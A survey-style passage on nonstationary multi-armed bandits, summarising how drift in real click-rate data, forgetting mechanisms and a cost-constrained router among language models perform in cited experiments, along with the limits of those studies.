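Real click rates often move together. In *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling*, Kim (2026) analysed 86 comparisons between a standard and a modified version of a service, from 71 experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS. After removing sampling noise, Kim found that the standard version's success rate had a median standard deviation over time of 0.34 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.013 for the difference between the versions. For a success rate of 10%, a shift of 0.34 raises it to about 13.5%, while a shift of 0.013 raises it to about 10.1%.

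Most of the drift at ASOS therefore didn't affect which version was better, so the budget B would greatly overstate the difficulty. This supports measures such as significant shifts, which ignore movements that all arms share.

Kim also simulated bandits using success rates estimated from the 71 experiments. One version of Thompson sampling stored each arm's absolute rate, and another stored only the differences between arms and re-estimated their shared level in every batch. The first version's regret averaged 4,848 successes per experiment and the second's averaged 3,317, although a single experiment accounted for 72% of the gap. Making the second version discard a tenth of its evidence at each update raised its regret by 376 on average and helped in only 26 experiments. In 58 of the 71 experiments, the arms were so similar that the two versions' expected successes differed by less than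 0.1%.

ASOS may not be typical. In the Open Bandit recommendation log, Kim found that the differences varied more than the shared level, but clicks were too sparse for a firm conclusion.

Some drift also repeats. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) examines KuaiRec, a log from a video service, and finds that the average reward from random recommendations tends to be high on Sundays and low on Mondays. A drift budget counts each return to an earlier state as further drift, and a short window discards one Sunday's data before the next Sunday. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) reports the consequence in a periodic environment, where two algorithms designed for abrupt changes did worse than the others, while ordinary LinUCB caught up as the same conditions recurred.

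The best option can also change often. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses click rates for five news articles on Yahoo's front page, measured over 18 intervals of 5,000 rounds. The best article changed 11 times. The paper's theory requires smooth drift, so the paper connects the measured rates with straight lines and simulates new clicks from the resulting curves. The simulation satisfies the smoothness assumption by design and can't show whether the original click rates did.

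In *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Loh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a new algorithm on Microsoft's MIND news log, where it chose from up to eight articles per visit. Every 100 steps it discarded about 20% of its stored samples. It got 12.4% more clicks than the algorithms they compared it with. Static neural networks did better at first but fell behind as click rates drifted. The algorithms also differed in how they modelled users and articles, so discarding samples may explain only part of the gain. Loh and colleagues' regret theorem for the new algorithm covers only fixed click rates, and they leave a bound under drift to future work.

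Adding artificial drift to real data tests forgetting more cleanly, but it doesn't test whether real drift fits the theory. Chen (2025) did this with film ratings and the Open Bandit log in *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*. A well-tuned sliding window performed well, while discounted UCB had linear regret. The two had performed almost equally in Garivier and Moulines's simulations, so the ranking depends on the test and probably on the tuning.

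### Routing queries among language models

A router must handle changes in the quality and price of the models it uses. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) combines LinUCB with discounting and a mechanism that keeps the average cost per request below a limit. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives it a memory of about 333 requests. Taberner-Miller tested it with three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro) on 1,824 prompts from public benchmarks, used another language model to grade the answers, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

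In one experiment, Mistral's score fell by about 18% to 0.75 for the middle 608 prompts, while its price stayed the same. With a moderate spending limit, the router cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50%, so it still sent half of them to Mistral even though Llama's average score was 0.79 at about a twentieth of the price. After Mistral recovered, its share rose only to 54%, and the average score reached 97.5% of its original level.

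In another experiment, Gemini's price temporarily fell to almost zero. The router used it more, which raised the average score by up to 0.071, and its spending returned to the limit when the old price came back. With discounting but no cost control, the router spent up to 5.5 times the limit, because forgetting old data made its estimates for expensive models more uncertain, which led it to try them more often.

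None of the regret bounds covers this router. Taberner-Miller explains that the cost control and the discounting break the assumptions of the existing theorems, and so tests compliance with the spending limit by experiment. The horizon of 1,824 prompts is also short for the theory. With 26 features, LinUCB's stationary regret bound, of order d√T, is about 1,100 before accounting for drift.

The experiments were easier than real use. Taberner-Miller chose the timing and size of the changes, the grades had no random noise, and feedback arrived without delay. The recorded answers couldn't depend on the router's choices, so the environment was oblivious. Replaying the Microsoft news log has the same limitation, so neither study tests what happens when users or competitors respond to the algorithm.
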